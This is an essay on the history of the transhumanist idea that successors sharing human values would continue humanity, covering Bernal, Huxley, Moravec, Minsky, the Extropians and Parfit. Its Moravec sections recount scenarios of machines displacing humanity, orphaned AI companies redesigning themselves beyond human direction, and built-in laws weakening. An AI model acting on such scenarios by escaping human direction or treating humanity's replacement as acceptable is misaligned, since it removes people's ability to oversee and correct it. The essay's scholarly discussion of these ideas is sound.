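# Transhumanist roots of the idea that shared values make posthuman successors ours

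## What does it mean for posthumans to continue humanity?

Transhumanism is the view that humans should use technology to pass beyond their present biological limits. It became an organised movement in the late 1980s, mostly in California, and its writers expected some people to become or build beings far more capable than any human. Several of them argued that humanity would not end when such beings took over, because what is worth keeping about humanity is not biological. Successors would continue humanity if they carried on human capacities, human values, or both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and other writers on AI later used a version of this idea to reject machines with unrelated goals as our successors.

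In one of the plainest statements of the idea, Bostrom (2003) wrote in *The Transhumanist FAQ* that what is valuable about us is "our aspirations and ideals, our experiences, and the kinds of lives we lead", not human shape or the details of human biology. Aspirations and ideals are values, but experiences and kinds of lives are not, and a being might have the first without the others. Transhumanists have also disagreed about how much continuity to expect. Farman (2022), in *Transhumanism*, found them claiming the Enlightenment as their heritage while predicting a radical break with human history. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, likewise concluded that they picture the passage to posthumanity as both continuity and radical change.

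### Transhuman, posthuman, uploading, Singularity

A transhuman is a being partway between human and posthuman. The futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, introduced the word as shorthand for "transitional human". The signs he listed of being transhuman included plastic surgery, a globetrotting lifestyle, androgyny and the rejection of traditional family values. Bostrom doubted that any of these bring a person closer to posthumanity, and thought the concept too vague to tell whether people today are already transhuman.

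Bostrom defined posthumans as beings whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so radically that they are no longer unambiguously human. A posthuman in this sense could be a biological human after many augmentations, an enhanced upload, or a completely synthetic artificial intelligence. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ*, from about 2003, defines posthumans more narrowly as what humans could become by removing the limits of their condition. This definition requires posthumans to have a human past, which Bostrom's does not. Bostrom's is more useful here because much of the later dispute concerns machines that were never human. "Successor" is broader still, and covers any kind of being that takes over from humanity as the main shaper of the future.

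Uploading means copying or moving a person's mind from the brain to a computer. Bostrom (2005) describes the steps in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. Technicians would first scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into automated microscopes. They would then reconstruct the network of neurons from the scan, combine it with computational models of each type of neuron, and run the whole structure on a powerful computer. In a more gradual variant, surgeons would replace one neuron at a time with an implant or a simulation until no biological cortex remained.

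The FAQ describes a widely accepted view that a person survives if certain information patterns persist, such as memories, values, attitudes and emotional dispositions, and if earlier stages of the person help cause later ones. Bostrom thought an upload could meet both conditions and so be the same person as the original. He admitted that several copies of one mind would raise problems for this view, such as which copy owns the original person's property.

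The Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which events become hard to predict. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human at such activities could design better machines than humans can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that the technical means for superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. Bostrom pointed out that the idea combines two claims, that change will be abrupt and that it will be unpredictable. Abrupt change might still be predictable, so anyone who expects both has to argue for each.

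The idea of the Singularity made it harder to explain how posthumans would continue humanity. A person who augments herself over centuries has time to notice what she is losing, but I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine might far surpass human intelligence without any human becoming posthuman.

### Four tests and four cases

People who ask whether posthumans would continue humanity may have different tests in mind. Under the most conservative test, which is biological, successors continue humanity if they are living organisms descended from humans. Transhumanists rejected that test more or less by definition.

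Under the lineage criterion, by contrast, successors continue humanity if they descend from it by birth, upbringing or construction. This is the sense in which the roboticist Hans Moravec could describe intelligent machines as humanity's children. Under the capacities criterion, successors continue humanity if they have its distinctive abilities, such as reason and creativity, to an equal or greater degree. Under the values criterion, they continue humanity if they care about what humans care about, or would care about on reflection. The criterion includes reflection because humans disagree and change their minds, so a list of their present opinions would make a poor standard.

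Four imagined successors pull these tests apart. They and the table below are an expository device, and no transhumanist text sets them out together.

- Case A: uploaded people who keep their memories and values.
- Case B: machines that humans build from scratch and that hold human values.
- Case C: machines abler than any human, also built by humans, with goals unrelated to human values.
- Case D: biological descendants who have lost what we value.

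Suppose that the successors in every case are at least as intelligent as present humans.

| Successors | Biology | Lineage | Capacities | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Uploaded people | No | Yes, each began as a person | Yes | Yes |
| B. Built machines with human values | No | Yes, by construction | Yes | Yes |
| C. Abler machines with unrelated goals | No | Yes, by construction | Yes | No |
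| D. Descendants without our values | Yes | Yes, by birth | Yes | No |

Every case passes the broad lineage criterion, which would exclude invading aliens but nothing that humans produce. If only birth counts as lineage, D passes but B and C fail. Only the values criterion separates B from C.

The table has no column that separates case A from case B, but most readers will feel that they differ, because people survive in A and everyone may be dead in B. The machines in B might cherish friendship and music as we do, but they have nobody's memories, and no earlier stage of a person caused their present state in the way the survival view requires. The continuation of humanity is therefore separate from the survival of humans, and an author can care about one without being much concerned about the other.

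The "yes" for D under capacities is also less certain than the rest. Bostrom's list of what people hope to gain as posthumans includes an increased capacity for "pleasure, love, artistic appreciation, and serenity". If those count as capacities, descendants who had lost what we value might fail the capacities test as well. Reason and creativity are easier to describe without mentioning what they are for.

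Bostrom's 2003 position clearly covers A and could also cover B, since he allowed for synthetic posthumans and did not base human worth on biology. C would be posthuman by his definition but would share none of our aspirations, and D would share only our biology, which he considered inessential. However, he also wrote that posthumans may have concerns we cannot understand, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that such concerns still express our ideals.

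### Two precedents: Bernal and Huxley

The argument predates the transhumanist movement. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal described a humanity that discards its body in stages. He regarded a civilised worker's limbs as parasites that consume nine-tenths of the energy in his food, and thought that only the brain counts. His future human spends sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, free for dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons then move the brain to a short cylinder, where an artificial system supplies it with blood and its nerves connect to instruments and mechanical manipulators. Brains wired together form compound minds, in which a dying member's memories and feelings pass to the group. Later, synthetic apparatus replaces the brain cells, and Bernal denied that this would break the continuity of consciousness.

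By the end, the biological heritage has effectively vanished, and a new life replaces it that "conserves none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". This view rejects the biological test some sixty years before the Extropians, and whether the new life continues humanity then depends entirely on what "spirit" means.

Bernal wanted daring and experiment to persist, not the desires that people have now. He called daring and experiment the essential quality of life, and they are closer to a capacity, or perhaps a temperament, than to any set of human ends. He expected people to change their bodies even though this would alter their minds in ways nobody could foresee. "Becoming different we desire something new," he wrote, adding that an educated Athenian would hardly have seen modern civilisation as the culmination of his own efforts. Later writers would call this value drift, the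 gradual change in what a lineage or civilisation cares about. Many of them fear it, but Bernal thought that staleness would set in only where development stopped. *The Man of the Future*, a newspaper review from the time, included both the suppression of most present desires and appetites and the loss of the body in its summary of his programme.

Bernal also saw that technicians and experts, perhaps ten per cent of the world's population, might alter themselves and leave for space while everyone else stayed on Earth in a "human zoo" so well run that its inhabitants never noticed. He thought his general scheme had about an even chance of happening. He described the split in two ways and did not choose between them: either a new species leaves humanity behind, or "the humanity that counts" changes together and abandons those "too stupid or too stubborn to change". The two descriptions cover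 the same physical events and differ only in their test of what continues humanity. He allowed that the better organised beings might have to reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. Of the four cases, Bernal would have readily accepted A, and he had little reason to reject C as long as the machines kept exploring. D would have interested him only if the descendants were still developing, since he considered unaltered humans an evolutionary dead end.

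The biologist Julian Huxley wanted much less. In his 1957 essay *Transhumanism*, he proposed the word for the belief that the human species can transcend itself as a whole, with "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He compared humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of evolution, who had not asked for the job and could not refuse it. The job was to realise human possibilities to the fullest. He thought most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual potential. He discussed education, a more favourable social environment and techniques of spiritual development as ways to do better, and did not mention mind uploading or thinking machines.

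Huxley's phrase seems to limit how far the change may go, but he closed by predicting an existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, a human ancestor of several hundred thousand years ago. Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, offers a way to reconcile the two by describing Huxley as trying to unite a humanist belief in some core essence or potential with an evolutionary view of humans as a work in progress. On that reading, man remains man by realising what was already in him. Huxley's standard is therefore a capacities criterion anchored in human nature. It would count against D if the descendants had lost the depth of inner life he prized, but it is unclear how it applies to machines, which his essay left out.

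The Extropians disliked Huxley's phrase "man remaining man". The Extropy Institute's FAQ contrasts it with the transhumanism of the philosopher Max More, who meant a transformation from human to posthuman, and complains that Huxley had "single-tracked the future".

### The groups and their dates

More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy* magazine in 1988, naming it after a word Morrow had coined as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. In the sixth issue, in 1990, More defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that "seek to guide us towards a posthuman condition". Bostrom's history dates the Extropy Institute to 1992, but the Institute's own FAQ dates it to 1988, probably counting from the magazine. Bostrom thought the Institute's conferences mattered less than its mailing list, the extropians list, where many people first encountered transhumanist ideas in the mid-1990s.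 The economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscience student Anders Sandberg were among the list's regulars. More's Extropian Principles set out the group's shared values.

Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998, hoping for a movement that was more academically respectable and open to all political views. More than fifty people commented on drafts of its FAQ, and Bostrom (1999) announced the first version in *The FAQ is completed!* on 20 February 1999. Bostrom's 2005 history still names a current president of the Extropy Institute, so the Institute and the Association overlapped for years, and Farman cannot be right that the Association grew out of the Institute's dissolution.

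Yudkowsky and the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky ran SL4, a mailing list for people who already took the Singularity seriously and wanted to argue about what to do. He and Hanson became the main writers of Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human reasoning that opened in 2006. In 2009 Yudkowsky's posts there became the founding material of LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion of AI alignment took place.

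## Why did Moravec and Minsky call intelligent machines humanity's children?

Hans Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, the year More and Morrow started *Extropy*. He directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University and had spent most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. In the book he predicted that cultural change would sweep the human race away and leave it "usurped by its own artificial progeny" (quoted on organism.earth). Moravec expected machines to displace humanity but still thought of this as an inheritance.

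### Culture as a second line of inheritance

Moravec began by claiming that humans have two forms of heredity. Genes pass from parent to child, while culture passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, more recently, machines. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), which briefly restates the book's argument, he added that culture is already by far the larger part of us, measured by information content. Culture also changes faster than genes, and inventions since movable type have sped up that change.

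Culture still depends on living humans, because somebody has to read the books and repair the machines. Moravec expected this dependence to end. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He called this a genetic takeover. The essay *Memetic Takeover* traces the term to a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, who argued that several such takeovers had already happened on Earth. Moravec used it in the title of a chapter, *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989). He saw DNA as one carrier of inheritance among others, so a lineage could outlast it.

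Moravec concluded that machines which carried on our culture would be our heirs, whatever their bodies were like. In 1991 he described robots as "learning our skills, sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values", and called them the children of our minds. He expected most of them to expand into space and leave behind a nature preserve for humans, much like Bernal's human zoo. Our biological heritage would also survive, at least in libraries, but would matter far less.

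Recent work supports Moravec's premise about the speed of culture. Nautilus' *Has Culture Overtaken Genes in Human Evolution?* reports that the economist Timothy Waring and the ecologist Zachary Wood argue that culture has overtaken genes as the leading force in human evolution. However, they mean cultural practices that help living people adapt and solve problems. Their work gives no reason to think that culture could continue without people, or that humanity would continue if it did.

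Moravec also offered a timetable. By comparing the human retina with computer vision programs, he estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match a retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain. Computing had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, so he expected hardware to match the brain within fifty years. He predicted four generations of general-purpose robots, from about the level of a reptile in 2000–2010 to machines that could reason like humans by 2030–2040.

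### The robot surgeon

Moravec admitted that some people would find life pointless if they had to stare at their ultra-intelligent progeny and listen to discoveries explained in baby talk. He proposed a way for them to join in and described it in a story about an operation.

The patient is fully conscious. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the first few millimetres of tissue, and the surgeon writes a program that models how that layer behaves. Electrodes feed the program the same inputs the tissue receives. Patient and surgeon compare the program's signals with the original ones, and the surgeon tunes the program until the two match almost perfectly. When the patient is satisfied, the program takes over from the layer, and the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer. Eventually the skull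 is empty, but the patient has never lost their train of thought. The surgeon lifts the hand and the body dies. After a moment of quiet and darkness, the patient opens their eyes in a new body, in the style and colour they chose.

Whether the patient has survived depends on what a person is. On the body-identity theory, a person is a particular living body, so the patient died during the operation. Moravec held the pattern-identity theory, on which a person is only the pattern and process going on in the head and body. "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is jelly." Charles Rubin quotes these lines in The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (2003), a long attack on Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The philosopher Derek Parfit had already defended a related view of persons. Later, Max More wrote a dissertation on the subject, and Bostrom's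 FAQ described a view of survival close to Moravec's.

Moravec had been thinking along these lines since high school. When another student said that no machine could ever be truly human, he suggested replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. Platt tells the story in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile of Moravec for *Wired*. The surgeon's operation appeals to the same intuition, since no single layer seems important enough for its removal to kill someone. But many small changes can add up to a large one, which is why the surgeon has to check every layer against the original. That check covers only signals, so someone who believes that experience depends on living tissue could accept every measurement and still think that the patient gradually faded out.

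Rubin objected that our bodies matter more to who we are than Moravec allowed. Ageing changes what we long for and understand, as well as how fast we can run. He thought an upload would resemble the original person about as closely as an adult resembles the baby they once were. This comparison helps Moravec more than it hurts him, because we think people survive the change from baby to adult.

Moravec has a harder time explaining what happens after the operation, when the patient immediately starts to rewrite the pattern that the surgeon took great care to preserve. The patient finds a control marked "speed" and turns it from 1 to 10,000. Conversations with old friends now seem to take hours, so the patient edits their own mind to delay boredom, and then needs more memory for the long trains of thought that follow. When their friends complain that they have become more like the machines than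 the human they once were, Moravec comments, "That's life."

In a passage that Rubin quotes, Moravec wrote that immortals "must die bit by bit" as they replace parts of themselves to keep up with their competitors. Each would in time become a completely changed being, shaped more by outside challenges than by its own desires, with its present memories and interests archived at best. He concluded that a mind transplant would mainly indulge the sentimentality of individual humans for a while. If people survive only as long as their pattern does, nobody survives for long in this future, uploaded or not, but Moravec did not count this as a reason to avoid it.

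### From one person to a whole species

The surgeon in Moravec's thought experiment operates on a single patient, but Moravec wanted a conclusion about humanity. Part of the reasoning applies to both. If a mind can run on something other than neurons, humanity's successors can have minds without neurons, and a robot's material alone doesn't disqualify it as humanity's heir. Anyone who accepts pattern identity for persons should therefore also stop requiring humanity's heirs to be biological.

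The surgeon checks each copied layer against the original brain, but engineers who build a robot from scratch can check it only against a task or a specification. The robot may learn from thousands of people without continuing the life of any of them. Pattern identity therefore supports case A, the uploaded people, but not case B or case C, the machines that did not begin as people.

Moravec could answer that humanity's pattern is its culture, and that the robots would carry it on. But it is unclear what would count as an accurate copy of a culture. Human culture includes both slavery and the arguments against it, and a machine that learned all of it would still have to favour some parts over others. A mind can also know about a value without holding it, as a historian can explain why the Aztecs sacrificed prisoners without wishing to do the same. In Moravec's future the robots keep our genes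 in libraries, where the genes no longer shape anybody, and they could likewise store our values without acting on them.

Moravec's wording left open whether humanity would be replaced or survive in a new form. In the abstracts of *The Universal Robot* and *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he wrote that humanity would have either produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself into something quite new, "depending on your point of view".

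Perhaps Moravec cared little about the difference because he expected it to vanish. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, observe that for Moravec and Kurzweil, uploading makes people functionally equivalent to AIs that were never human. If the two kinds of being end up alike, their origins may seem unimportant in hindsight, but they matter a great deal to a person who has to decide beforehand whether to be uploaded or replaced by somebody else.

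### Minsky's version

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, took up Moravec's comparison in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, which *Scientific American* published in October 1994. He began with the average life span, which had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, while the maximum had stayed near 115. Minsky doubted that biology could raise the maximum far, so he expected people to replace their failing organs, often with artificial ones. He made an exception for brain transplants, because anyone who swapped their brain for another would lose "the knowledge and the processes that constitute your identity".

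Minsky proposed to extend and replace the brain part by part instead. He thought a copy would work as long as each part had the same effects on the other parts as the original did. A million tiny construction machines, each making a thousand components per second, could build a machine of a trillion components in minutes. Storing a person's memories would be even easier. The researcher Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments in which people never learned and retained more than about two bits per second for long. At that rate, a person learning twelve hours a day for a century would retain about three billion bits, which would have fitted on a compact disc.

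By the end of this process, people would have made themselves into machines. Minsky saw little sense in asking whether machines would replace us, because the question separates "us" from "them". He preferred Moravec's term "mind-children", which he then also used for minds that people would design from the start. These could think a million times faster than we do, so that half a minute might seem to them as long as a year, and they could begin life knowing more than human babies do. His objection to "us" and "them" works well for people who gradually replace their own brains, but much less well for a designed mind that shares no memories with any human, and he offered no separate argument for that case.

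Minsky concluded, "Will robots inherit the earth? Yes, but they will be our children." He wrote that we owe our minds to the lives and deaths of every creature that took part in evolution, and that our job is to make sure all this work does not end in "meaningless waste".

### What the machines would have to value

Both men relied on the lineage and capacities criteria. The robots would come from us and learn from us, and they would be better than we are at reasoning and discovery. Moravec also mentioned values, and in *Robot* (1999) he still wrote that intelligent machines would "share our goals and values". But he offered this as a prediction about how robots would develop, not as a condition for being our children. His earlier phrase "shaped by our values" is a weaker claim, since children who rebel against their parents' values are also shaped by them.

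Moravec based this prediction on the robots' education. He told Platt that while robots remained "in our thrall" they would learn everything from us, and that their goals and methods would be "imitations of ours". But his designs left more to the engineers than this suggests. His second-generation robots have "pain" and "pleasure" programs, which make a robot less or more likely to repeat its recent actions. A robot that keeps banging its elbow while it chops beef for Stroganoff learns to use its other hand. The choice of such programs gives each robot its character. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec gave automated companies a similar structure. Powerful reasoning modules would plan a company's actions, while much simpler modules decided which outcomes were desirable, so making the company more intelligent would not by itself change its goals.

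Moravec did demand good behaviour from machines on Earth. He wanted the companies to have something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics built in, perhaps all of corporate law, along with clauses requiring law-abiding companies to suppress outlaws. Platt pointed out that these clauses were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system seemed unstable. Moravec agreed, and said that designing the machines and their laws would be "the most important thing humanity ever does".

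An alignment researcher could say the same today, but Moravec wanted the laws mainly to protect what he called the long, comfortable retirement of the "original-model human race", not to test which machines deserved to succeed us. He also wrote that there should be "few qualms about keeping even very superior thinking machines in disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. This seems at odds with calling the machines our children, and in the same essay he called the early robots "literal-minded slaves".

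The retirement plan is also milder in tone than his earlier writing. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec introduced himself as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century". Truthdig groups him with Google's co-founder Larry Page and the computer scientist Richard Sutton, as people who would welcome or accept AI replacing us. That fits the 1989 article, but by 1993 Moravec was describing in detail how voters could keep biological humans safe and rich, although he still expected the future beyond Earth to belong to other beings.

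Minsky treated the values of the mind-children as an open question. He asked what they should know, how many of them we should make and "who should decide their attributes", and he thought no popular ethical system could answer these questions. When he presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. His scientist friends said they could use many centuries because there was so much to find out. Minsky agreed with his friends and found the others' resignation worrying. But if mind-children are to take after humanity, it is not obvious why they should share the values of the minority who write about them.

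Minsky thought ethics should consider larger entities, such as cultures and sciences, but he was wary of any that might get "locked into forms that resist all further growth". Bernal had worried about the same thing. Minsky might therefore have seen a machine that pursued one fixed goal forever as the waste he warned against, but a machine that kept learning would probably have satisfied him, whatever it cared about. Moravec's writings give no clear reason to reject case C.

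### Exes

Moravec described the machines' move into space, first in *The Age of Robots* and later in *Robot*. In this scenario, people may improve their biology within broad human limits. Those who want more must give up their legal standing as humans, including their vote and their income, and leave the Earth with a severance payment. Automated companies also move their research divisions into space, where land and energy are cheap. Some of the parent firms on Earth then fail, leaving these divisions unsupervised. Moravec called both the former humans and the former companies "Exes".

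The Exes would continually redesign themselves. Former humans would have no built-in laws. Former companies would, but Moravec expected these laws to matter less as the companies altered themselves without direction from human voters. Exes would also trade design tips, which would blur the difference between former people and former firms. They would compete, too. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and its materials and useful thoughts would be reorganised "to serve another's goals". Moravec wrote that selection would still ultimately determine which beings lasted.

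Moravec still gave reasons to expect Exes to behave decently. Nobody can foresee all the effects of changing their basic principles, so a prudent Ex would keep those that had long worked well. He imagined each Ex dividing its mind into a detailed design, which it often changed, and a constitution, which it almost never did. Reputation would also encourage decency, because an Ex could remember how billions of others had behaved, whereas humans can maintain relationships with only about two hundred people. Cheats would struggle to find partners, so he saw little reason for an Ex to "choose to become a psychopath".

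The reputation argument supports honesty among beings that have something to offer one another. It gives much less protection to humans, who would have little to trade, and an Ex could be a scrupulous business partner without caring about friendship or music. The constitutions would also change. Moravec expected the more effective ones to spread and the others to die out, until they had become "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world". Competition, much more than their human origin, would then decide which human principles remained.

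The Exes are hard to see as humanity's children in more than the genealogical sense. Moravec feared that people who stayed too long on slow Earth before going Ex would routinely be eaten, and he compared the few who escaped to newly hatched turtles scrambling for the sea under swooping birds, which stand for the mind-children. In the interview with Platt, he described a company's orphaned research division as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". He still expected great things of such beings, and in *Robot* he imagined posthuman society spreading through the universe as a "Mind Fire".

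A defender of Moravec could reply that all parents lose touch with their remote descendants. People today have little in common with their ancestors of fifty thousand years ago, and few regard this as a betrayal. But human nature has mostly stayed the same through all that cultural change, because genes change slowly. Exes can rewrite their equivalent of genes many times within a present-day human lifespan, so the parents could still be alive when their children became strangers to them.

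### What parents can expect

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, rejected the comparison to children in his April 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. He took seriously the prospect that intelligent robots would arrive soon, but he doubted that people who downloaded themselves into machines would remain themselves, or even human. He thought a robot's existence would probably be unlike a human one in any sense we understand, so robots would in no sense be our children, and humanity might well be lost. He urged people to give up research that was too dangerous.

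Joy's "in no sense" goes too far, since the robots would at least owe their existence to us. He and Moravec disagreed about whether descent from us would make the robots our children, as Moravec thought, or whether they would have to be like us, as Joy thought. Human children ordinarily both descend from their parents and resemble them, so the usual meaning of "children" doesn't settle the disagreement.

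Moravec also said in 1995 that, in the long term, robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children were, according to Elon University's collection of old predictions. Rubin asked why robots would bother. Love and curiosity might lead some of us to bring back dead ancestors, but these are human traits, and machines that designed themselves would decide which human traits to keep. He thought Moravec's followers had put so much effort into listing our deficiencies that the machines would have little reason to keep the qualities we like best. He suggested that "prey" might be a better word than "parent" for a species that had lost an evolutionary competition to its own creations.

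Rubin assumed too quickly that the machines would lack our better traits. Engineers choose at least some of what a robot wants, and a robot that already cared about people would have a reason to preserve that concern when it redesigned itself. But this reply works only if the engineers succeed, and it bases the case for the robots on their values rather than on their descent or intelligence.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, wrote on his blog, The Technium, that he generally liked Moravec's idea that robots are our children. He noted that parents train children for "the inevitable letting go", and argued that a child who never left our control would disappoint us and that keeping her there would be cruel. This is good advice for parents of teenagers because teenagers have human emotions and a human conscience, most of which no parent had to design. A robot's builders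 would have to design whatever emotions and conscience it had.

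## What did the Extropians want to carry over from humans to posthumans?

The Extropians mostly avoided the problem of designing a successor's conscience because they expected to become the successors themselves. In *From Human to Posthuman*, More suggested that humanity's time was almost up because "we will transcend our humanity", not because we would destroy ourselves. He put Moravec's *Mind Children* among the first ten books on the Extropians' reading list, but he described people who would live to enjoy what they had become, whereas Moravec described heirs.

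People who turn themselves into posthumans bring along whatever they care about, if they themselves survive the change. The Extropians therefore spent a lot of time discussing what survival requires. In a mailing-list post, Sullivan (1997) called identity a central concern for any being that can radically transform itself. More asked in another post, *Identity, copies, and survival*, whether anyone knew how often the extropians list had discussed the topic since 1991.

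### The definition of 1990

More introduced transhumanism as a philosophy in a 1990 essay and later repeated his full definition in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*. The definition covers philosophies of life that want intelligent life to keep evolving, and to evolve faster, so that it passes beyond its "currently human form and human limitations". Science and technology would make this possible, and "life-promoting principles and values" would guide it.

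In this definition, More described continuing the evolution of intelligent life, and did not name humanity or any particular person as the thing to preserve. Taken alone, the clause about intelligent life expresses a capacities criterion, which a species of clever machines could satisfy even if no human had ever become one of them.

The Extropians were willing to give up the human form and its limits. Max More wrote that transhumanists do not see human nature as "having any claim on our allegiance". They see it as one point on an evolutionary path and think people can reshape it in ways they judge valuable. He expected posthumans to be free of disease, ageing and inevitable death, and to have more joy and less anger, "or whatever changes each individual prefers".

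The values clause might exclude case C, the abler machines with unrelated goals. But it is unclear whether the posthumans must hold life-promoting values themselves or whether such values need only have guided the people who started the process. If the latter, the posthumans could abandon those values. "Life-promoting" is also vague, since a machine civilisation might promote life of its own kind.

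More and Vita-More (2013), in *The Transhumanist Reader*, restated the definition but replaced the 1990 version's "intelligent life" with "human life". Under the newer wording, a machine species without human ancestors no longer qualifies, because human life has to do the evolving. The change may be only a loose paraphrase, since More's own chapter in the same book keeps the original wording.

### The Extropian Principles

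Max More first published a statement of Extropian values in 1990 and kept revising it. *The Extropian Principles* listed five principles in version 2.6 (More, 1996) and seven in version 3.0 (More, 1998). *Principles of Extropy*, version 3.11 (More, 2003), kept the same seven. The table sorts the contents of these versions into capacities and values, but only roughly, because More often praised an ability and the wish to use it in the same sentence.

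| 1996 | 1998 and 2003 | Capacities | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion | Perpetual Progress | Intelligence, wisdom, effectiveness, long life | Wanting to improve without end |
| Self-Transformation | Self-Transformation | Greater physical and mental powers | Willingness to experiment on oneself |
| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | None | Hopeful action in place of gloom or passive faith |
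| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology | Tools that extend human abilities | Using science to improve life |
| Spontaneous Order | Open Society | None | Tolerance, liberty, voluntary cooperation |
| Within Self-Transformation | Self-Direction | Self-control | Autonomy and respect for other people's autonomy |
| Within Self-Transformation | Rational Thinking | Reasoning | Honesty and openness to criticism |

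Most of these values concern how to pursue one's goals, whatever they are. A composer and a property developer could both follow all seven principles and want different things. This was More's intention. He wrote in 1998 that the Principles were not "absolute truths or universal values", and he expected people to choose their own purposes.

Extropy itself consists almost entirely of capacities. In 1996 More defined it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. By 2003 the definition had changed to the extent of a system's intelligence, functional order, vitality, and "capacity and drive for improvement". This added a motive, but only the motive to improve. The machines in case C could score very well under either definition.

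Benevolence is the main exception, and More gave it increasing attention over time. In the 1996 version, he recommended a benevolent attitude towards "all those who respect our rights". In 1998 he called benevolence a virtue, a disposition to be helpful without any duty to sacrifice one's own interests. It included politeness, patience and honesty. He also added emotional development to physical and intellectual development.

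The AI researcher Ben Goertzel saw something harsher in the movement. In *The Extropian Creed*, he described More's outlook as a mix of Ayn Rand's individualism and Nietzsche's rejection of ordinary morality, and noted that More had once equated the "optimal Extropian" with Nietzsche's superman. The attacks on the state in the 1996 version support the comparison with Rand, but the later passages on benevolence don't fit the comparison with Nietzsche well. Part of the difference may be tone, since More (1998) told the list when he circulated the draft of *Extropian Principles 3.0* that he wanted it to feel "more sober".

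In 1996 More defined posthumans as "persons of unprecedented physical, intellectual, and psychological capacity". The definition doesn't mention values, but right before it he wrote that people become transhuman "only when we have fully integrated these values into our lives". They would then be ready to rebuild their bodies and brains. Unlike FM-2030, who had counted plastic surgery among the signs of being transhuman, More made the transhuman stage a moral preparation for the posthuman one. This order is sensible because someone who can rewrite their own mind will do so according to whatever values they have at the time.

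Version 3.0 omits the closing passage of 1996. In its introduction, More instead called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence". This sounds closer to Moravec, because intelligence is now what develops and humans are one phase of it. But a few paragraphs later More placed humans between "our animal heritage and our posthuman future", which suggests that the posthumans will still be us. In 2003 he kept this second description and applied it to humans "as we currently exist", which allows the reading that humanity changes rather than ends.

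### Parfit on what survival involves

Max More found his theory of the self in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit was a reductionist, which means he thought that a person's continued existence consists only of physical and psychological relations. He rejected the common assumption that a person is something beyond a body and a series of experiences, such as a soul.

Parfit distinguished two psychological relations, connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as when a later stage of a person remembers what an earlier stage did, carries out its intention, or still has the same belief or desire. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit called it strong when at least half the usual number of links hold from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty who has no memories, plans or opinions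 in common with the girl she was at five is barely connected to her. But each day of her life was strongly connected to the next, so she is continuous with the girl and is the same person.

A posthuman could be continuous with a human who lived a thousand years earlier, even if they had nothing in common. Whether the human has any reason to care about the posthuman is a separate question.

As More read him, Parfit thought that a person could reasonably care less about a future self as the direct links between them weakened. Reductionism also made death seem less bad to Parfit. He imagined a machine that destroys a traveller on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. People fear that the replica would lack whatever makes a person the same over time, but reductionists believe no such extra thing exists in ordinary life either. Parfit concluded that ordinary survival is about as bad as being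 destroyed and replicated.

In his 1995 doctoral dissertation, *The Diachronic Self*, which he later posted on his blog, More (2014) accepted most of this theory but rejected the conclusion about death. He pointed out that people once believed a vital force separated living things from dead ones. When biologists found no such force, nobody concluded that we had never been alive. More thought that people had always valued their interests, desires and goals, so learning that no soul lay behind these gave them no reason to value their lives less.

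### Why More put values first

Parfit had said little about which psychological links matter most. In chapter 3 of *The Diachronic Self*, Max More listed eight kinds: memories, intentions, dispositions, beliefs, abilities, desires, values and projects. He ranked memories lowest and ordinary beliefs just above them. He ranked values and projects highest because they shape so much else, including which skills a person learns and which desires they act on.

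To show how little memory counts, More imagined a timid man with no interest in politics acquiring Winston Churchill's memories of the Second World War. The man would remember giving the speeches, but he would interpret the memories through his own character, and only a small part of Churchill would survive in him. But someone who lost every specific memory in an accident and kept their values, projects and basic dispositions would still be recognisably the same person.

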